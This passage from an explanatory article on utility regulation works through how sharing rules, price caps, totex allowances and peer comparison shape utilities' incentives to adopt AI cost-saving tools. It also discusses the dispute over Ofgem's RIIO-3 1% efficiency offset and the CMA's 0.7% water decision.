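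| b | Customers pay the costlier utility ($m) | Customers pay the cheaper utility ($m) | Average ($m) | Cheaper utility's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 88 | 91 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 93 | 91 | 92 | 8 |
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 10 |

When b is 0, neither utility installs the tool. At 0.4, a utility keeps 40% of the $10 million the tool saves, which is just enough to justify the effort of installing it. At 0.8, the reorganization becomes worthwhile too. But the cheaper utility also collects b times the $10 million cost advantage it already had, so customers pay for profit that rewards no effort. In this example, customers do best at 0.4, even though the reorganization doesn't happen.

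The best b depends on how uncertain the regulator is about the firm's costs. If the two possible costs were only $2 million apart, customers would pay an average of $92.8 million with b at 0.8 and $93.4 million with b at 0.4, so the stronger incentive would be better. AI probably widens the gap, since utilities of the same size may differ greatly in how usable their records are for software, and a wider gap is a reason to lower b. But AI also lets the same effort cut costs further, which is a reason to raise it. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

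Laffont and Tirole propose offering a menu of contracts and letting the firm choose. The regulator could offer either the sharing rule with b at 0.4 or a fixed price of $87 million. The higher-cost utility would lose $6 million a year at the fixed price, so it takes the sharing rule. The lower-cost one can earn $4 million either way, and a slightly higher fixed price would persuade it to choose the fixed price and reorganize. Customers then pay $94 million or $87 million, an average of $90.5 million, which is less than under any single contract in the table. In the general theory, the most efficient firm gets a fixed price and less efficient firms get weaker incentives.

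The ratchet effect can spoil the menu, because a firm that takes the fixed price reveals that it is cheap.

### The $10 million tool under a five-year cap

Under a typical price cap, prices can rise each year by inflation minus a productivity offset. With inflation at 3% and an offset of 1%, they can rise 2%. US multi-year rate plans work similarly, setting revenue several years in advance. *A Strategic Framework for Utility Cost Control* (Goldenberg, Rebane and colleagues, 2025), from the energy research group RMI, lists such plans among three ways to reward lower spending, alongside shared savings and equal treatment of capital and operating costs.

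Suppose a utility with costs of $100 million a year starts using an AI tool on the first day of a five-year cap, and the tool permanently cuts those costs by $10 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the saving has a present value of $125 million.

| Rule for the five years | Firm's gain ($m) | Customers' gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| No offset, firm keeps the whole saving | 40 | 85 |
| No offset, 50/50 sharing | 20 | 105 |
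| 1% offset, firm keeps the rest | 29 | 96 |
| 1% offset, 50/50 sharing of the rest | 14 | 111 |
| 3% offset, firm keeps the rest | 7 | 118 |

The offset is part of a, so it lowers the price by the same amount whether or not the utility installs the tool. With a 1% offset, a utility that doesn't install the tool loses $11 million over the five years, and installing it still leaves the utility $40 million better off than not installing it. The sharing rule changes b, which halves the tool's value to the utility.

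Sharing savings with customers discourages investment less if customers also share the cost of the tool. Without sharing, a utility would spend up to $40 million on a tool that saves $40 million during the cap. If customers bear half of the spending and receive half of those savings, the limit is still $40 million, because the utility pays $20 million to gain $20 million. Sharing then discourages only efforts that don't appear in the accounts, such as a manager's fight with another department.

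A utility's gain also depends on when it starts using the tool. If it starts with two years of the cap left, it gains only $18 million, so it is again tempted to wait for the next reset. A regulator could remove that temptation by letting the company keep every saving for five years from the day the saving begins.

Some US plans, called earnings sharing, share profit instead of costs. Suppose shareholders have $1 billion invested, the authorized return is 10%, and the utility keeps everything up to 11% and half of anything above that. Leaving out tax, the tool's $10 million saving adds one percentage point to the return. A utility earning 9.5% keeps the whole $10 million, one earning 10.5% keeps $7.5 million, and one already at 11% keeps $5 million. So the reward for the same saving depends on storms, interest rates and everything else that affected earnings that year. Above the threshold,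 a dollar spent on something managers would like costs shareholders only 50 cents. This may partly explain why, in the research on telephone companies, price regulation led to more digital equipment than earnings sharing did.

### One allowance for all spending

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, gives each network company a single allowance for total spending (totex), which combines operating and capital spending. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps a set share of the difference, whichever kind of spending fell. A set share of total spending goes into the rate base.

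Suppose the allowance is $200 million, the sharing rate is 50%, and half of all spending joins the rate base. The company pays $5 million for software that makes a $20 million substation upgrade unnecessary. It spends $15 million less, so it keeps $7.5 million. Its rate base is also $7.5 million smaller than it would have been, which costs shareholders about $0.5 million if the return on equity is two points above what they need. Under separate treatment, the company would recover the software fee with no profit and lose a return worth about $1.3 million on the substation.

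The combined allowance also makes it unimportant whether a company owns or rents its AI system, a distinction US regulators and accountants have focused on. Some capital bias remains, because when returns are generous, a company still gains from persuading the regulator that it needs a large allowance.

### Comparison with similar firms

A regulator can also base a firm's prices on what other firms spend. Suppose four similar utilities each have costs of $100 million, and the regulator allows each one the average cost of the other three. If one installs an AI tool that cuts its costs by $10 million, its allowance stays at $100 million and it keeps the full saving until another utility installs the tool. When all four have it, each allowance falls to $90 million and customers receive the whole saving, much as they would in a competitive industry.

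Ofgem uses a statistical model to estimate what each of the eight regional gas distribution networks, run by four companies, ought to spend, and expects the less efficient to catch up. The result depends heavily on how the model allows for differences between networks. SGN, one of the four companies, appealed against the model's weights for different causes of cost and against Ofgem's adjustment of its forecasts for replacing pipes of different diameters.

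Comparison also makes it costly for a firm to help its neighbors. In the example, each rival that copies the tool lowers the first utility's allowance by $3.3 million a year. Yet the British gas networks run a shared innovation portal, and customers fund much of what goes into it. Citizens Advice, a consumer body, argues in its *Application for Permission to Intervene in Energy Licence Modification Appeal 2026* (2026) that customers should therefore receive each idea's savings several times over. That would be fair, but the companies have a financial reason to share their ideas slowly.

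Shared savings apply the same principle to a single project. When software lets a utility avoid the $105 million project described earlier, shareholders need 7% of the saving to make up their loss if the authorized return is two percentage points above the cost of equity, and 14% if it is four points above. The weakness is that the payment depends on the utility's own estimate of what the unbuilt project would have cost.

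### Ofgem's 1% a year

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets prices for electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem initially approved £28.1 billion of spending and applied a productivity offset of 1% a year, according to the law firm Ashurst. Ofgem calls this offset ongoing efficiency. It covers improvements that even the best company should be able to make, and Ofgem applies it on top of any catching up required of weaker companies.

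Regulators estimate future productivity growth from past growth. Ofgem's adviser, the accounting firm Grant Thornton, looked at how fast output had grown in comparable industries beyond what extra labor, capital and materials would explain. The estimate depends on which industries and years are included. According to Citizens Advice, Grant Thornton's *Independent Report on OE* (2025) began with figures from −1% to 4.2%, then narrowed them to between 0.1% and 1.3%. The top of that range comes from 1997 to 2007 and the lower figures mostly from the weak years after the 2008 financial crisis, so neither period includes generative AI.

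The companies' proposals ranged from 0.1% to 0.7%, and all four gas distributors chose 0.5%. GEMA's *RIIO-3 Price Controls Response to Appeals* (2026), written for Ofgem's governing authority, gives two reasons why Ofgem took the highest proposal as its minimum. Companies and their consultants have an incentive to aim low because a lower figure means a larger allowance, and a technology available to one network is available to all. Ofgem then chose 1%, the midpoint between 0.7% and 1.3%, after weighing several factors it could not quantify. One was the more than £3 billion it had allowed the networks for information technology and digital projects, or 11% of their spending allowances.

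The gas distributors appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), arguing among other things that official forecasts put productivity growth across the UK economy at only about 0.5% a year from 2024 to 2030. Their consultancy, Economic Insight, also accuses Ofgem of relying on past regulatory decisions in its *Independent review of Ofgem's Draft Determination approach to ongoing efficiency*. This worry is reasonable because several British regulators have settled on 1%, and if each cites the others, their agreement adds little evidence.

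If the £28.1 billion is spread evenly over the five years, the difference between 1% and 0.5% is worth roughly £400 million. The full 1% offset lowers the allowances by about £0.9 billion, less than a third of what customers are providing for technology. This suggests that 1% is not an excessive return to ask for, although it isn't a fair test of the technology spending, because some of that spending replaces worn-out systems and the savings continue after 2031.

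### The argument over AI

Citizens Advice told the CMA that even 1% is too low because of AI. Its main evidence is a McKinsey pilot in which AI scheduling raised the productivity of field crews by 20% to 30%. It also cites a finding by BCG, another consultancy, that detailed computer models of a network can raise capital productivity by 15%.

These figures are much larger than 1%, but the pilot's gain is a one-time gain on part of a company's costs, while the offset applies to all costs and builds up to 4.9% over five years. If crews become 25% more productive, the same work takes 20% fewer hours. If field work is 30% of spending, the company saves 6% and beats the five-year target with this tool alone. If it is 15%, the company saves 3% and must find almost two percentage points elsewhere. Citizens Advice doesn't give the share. The scheduling figure also dates from 2023 and comes from a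 firm that sells such projects.

The networks' own estimates for particular projects are smaller. SGN's Intelligent Gas Grid uses data to manage leaks and pipe replacement. If networks throughout Britain adopt it, it could save £42 million on repairs by 2035 and £59 million on replacing pipes by 2032, or around £100 million across eight regions over about a decade.

Wales & West Utilities, a gas distributor, had argued that a business that runs pipes has less to gain from AI than an information business such as banking. Citizens Advice thinks the opposite, because a company that has used little data so far has more left to improve. Ofgem tends to agree with Citizens Advice. It points out that gas networks still depend on separate local systems, and that better data can change where crews dig as well as how the office runs. Both arguments are plausible, because a utility with poor records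 has more to gain from AI but also has to spend more before the AI works.

The companies argue that their spending plans already include the gains they expect from new technology, so an offset that relies on the same technology counts the same savings twice. Ofgem replies that a plan should contain the savings a company can identify, while the offset covers those nobody can yet foresee. This makes sense in principle, but it gives a company a reason to leave a promising tool out of its plan. The company then gets a higher allowance and can later use the tool to help meet the offset, as if the saving were new. Citizens Advice says outsiders have no way to check, and has suggested that the CMA ask for the companies' own project-by-project estimates.

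It also gives an example of customers paying twice. Several gas networks now have software that automatically prepares quotes for jobs such as disconnections, but they typically still charge customers assessment and design fees. If the productivity offset is too low, customers pay for work that the software has largely taken over.

The standard measurements may miss some AI savings. If a supplier sells a better tool at the old price, the improvement can show up in the statistics as more equipment instead of higher productivity. Ofgem cites this as a reason to aim above the historical figures, but it couldn't say how far above, and the companies complained about that.

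### The same judge, two numbers

The CMA issued its final determinations in the gas appeals on 29 October 2026. In its *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026), published in August, the CMA considered that Ofgem had not been wrong to choose 1%.

Earlier in the year, the CMA had used a lower figure for water. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, had applied 1% a year to its price controls for 2025 to 2030, and five companies asked the CMA to set their prices again. The CMA reduced the assumption to 0.7%, according to *Reflecting on final determinations by the CMA on 2024 price review* by the environmental services firm Adler & Allan. When the CMA first proposed this, Ofwat objected in its *Base and Enhancement PD Response* that some companies had assumed more than 0.7% in their own plans. It warned that customers might pay for inefficiency and that companies would have less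 reason to adopt new technology.

The warning about inefficiency is stronger than the one about technology. A lower offset raises the price customers pay, but a company that saves another £1 million keeps the same share of it whatever the offset.

The 0.7% for water and the 1% for energy conflict less than they seem to, because the law gives the CMA a different role in each industry. In water, it sets the price itself and must choose the figure it thinks best. In energy, it may overturn the regulator's decision only if that decision was wrong on one of five legal grounds. Neither figure is a finding about how much AI will save. The ten water companies that accepted Ofwat's decision keep Ofwat's 1%.

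Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* reports that the water decision gave the five companies £463 million of extra revenue, 17% of what they had asked for, which raises bills by an average of 2.2%. Most of the increase comes from higher spending on new projects and a higher permitted return.

### When the assumption is wrong

A regulator might assume that a company's $100 million in costs will fall 1% a year, when they actually fall at a different pace.

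| Actual yearly fall in costs | Company's gain or loss over five years ($m) | With 50/50 sharing ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −7 | −4 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | +14 | +7 |
| 3% | +28 | +14 |

If the assumption is too low, customers overpay until the next reset, when the regulator can see the lower costs. In the last row, the company's costs have fallen to $86 million by the fifth year, but customers still pay $95 million. If the assumption is too high, the company has to find savings that may not exist, borrow, or do less work. The gas distributor Cadent argued that the 1% would push its spending further over its allowance and leave investors with less than their basic return. Citizens Advice replied that Cadent had offered no evidence that it would overspend.

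Ofgem can change the number during the five years, but argues that following every new forecast would make the system unstable. Its assumption from December 2025 therefore applies until March 2031, which is a long time for a guess about technology that changes within months. Sharing is the easier protection, because it halves the cost of a mistake in either direction without anyone having to predict AI correctly. Ofgem's next controls for local electricity networks start in 2028. By then it should know what some companies saved with AI in 2026 and 2027, if it asks them to report it.

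Ofgem's choice of minimum could make the next estimate worse. National Grid's transmission company proposed 0.7%, and Ofgem made that the minimum for every company. Cadent says this will teach companies to propose less next time. Ofgem denies this, saying companies will have to justify whatever they propose. But Ofgem itself says companies already aim low, and it concedes that its rewards for good business plans do not cover ambitious efficiency estimates, so a company that expects AI to save 2% a year gains nothing by proposing that figure.

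### Cuts that look like savings

A company under a five-year cap can save $10 million a year with an AI tool, or by inspecting fewer pipes. Both produce the same profit and may look the same in the accounts. The damage from missed inspections could take longer than five years to appear, and by then customers may be paying for the repairs. The two kinds of saving are even harder to tell apart when AI software recommends fewer inspections, because the recommendation may be right, and nobody can be sure until some of the uninspected pipes have had time to fail.

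In *Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (2010), Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found that power cuts lasted longer at utilities under incentive plans but were not necessarily more frequent. Plans that included quality standards largely avoided the problem. When Medicare switched to fixed payments for hospitals, the hospitals shortened stays without substantial harm to patients' health.

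A standard works only if breaking it costs a company more than the company gains. If skipping inspections saves a company $10 million a year and it keeps half, it still gains $2 million after paying a $3 million penalty for extra leaks. Ofwat goes further for large projects by taking money back when a company doesn't deliver them, and the CMA mostly kept those rules for the five water companies. The rules protect customers when work isn't done at all, but they are less useful when a company does maintenance a little less often than it should.

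### Inflated forecasts

If a company keeps half of any underspending, an allowance set $10 million a year too high gives it an extra $5 million a year, even if it doesn't use AI or make any effort to save. Letting companies keep a larger share strengthens their incentive to cut costs, but also their incentive to exaggerate the costs they expect.

Ofgem expects companies to exaggerate their spending requests to some extent. In its current price controls, it allowed 85% of the basic spending that companies requested, up from 74% in its draft decision and 84% in the previous round, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. The cuts might mean that the companies exaggerated, or that Ofgem disagreed in good faith about what the networks need. But if companies come to expect 85%, one that needs £100 million has reason to ask for about £118 million.

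Ofgem also rewards companies for good business plans and penalizes poor ones, by up to about 0.12 percentage points of return. Six of the eight companies earned a reward. For a company with £1 billion of shareholders' money, the largest reward is worth about £1.2 million a year, much less than the £5 million it could gain at a 50% sharing rate from an allowance that is £10 million too high. Whether companies forecast AI savings honestly therefore depends mostly on the regulator's ability to detect understated forecasts.

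### Pressure to reopen a settlement

If a company finds large AI savings early in a five-year cap, its profits rise while customers' prices stay the same, as the rule intends. Ofgem told investors in its *RIIO-3 Investor Call* (2025) that it wanted companies to have a real opportunity to outperform because it was convinced that customers would benefit most. It also estimated that network charges would be £108 higher in 2031 than in 2025/26, partly offset by about £80 of savings elsewhere on the bill. Politicians may find it hard to defend rising profits when charges are rising too, a problem Exelon's PECO ran into in Pennsylvania before it had collected anything.

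The prices paid for British electricity networks suggest that buyers expect more than an ordinary return. Citizens Advice points out that Engie agreed to buy UK Power Networks for about 1.5 times the value of its regulated assets, and that Iberdrola paid about 1.6 times for most of Electricity North West. Ofgem has itself said that large premiums are hard to explain without returns that are too high or long-lasting outperformance. Buyers may be hoping for AI savings, growth in the networks, or both.

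A regulator can respond by collecting the expected gains in advance. In the previous round, Ofgem lowered the permitted return on the assumption that companies would beat their targets. Blackstone Chambers lists this deduction among the points that eight companies appealed, and the CMA ruled for the companies on it. The CMA's *Final Determination Order* also removed an extra efficiency requirement that Ofgem had added for past innovation funding, which cut Cadent's efficiency target for operating costs from 1.25% to 1.05% a year. Ofgem was more careful in the current round. It treated innovation as one consideration among several and did not put a number on it.

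The prospect of reopening weakens the incentive even if no reopening happens. If the company with the $10 million tool thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will take the savings away after two years, its expected gain falls from $40 million to $29 million. If it is certain of losing them after two years, the gain is $18 million, slightly less than the $20 million it would earn from a 50/50 sharing rule that lasts the full five years. A company that doubts the regulator's promise may therefore be more willing to invest in AI under the sharing rule, even though that rule looks less generous.
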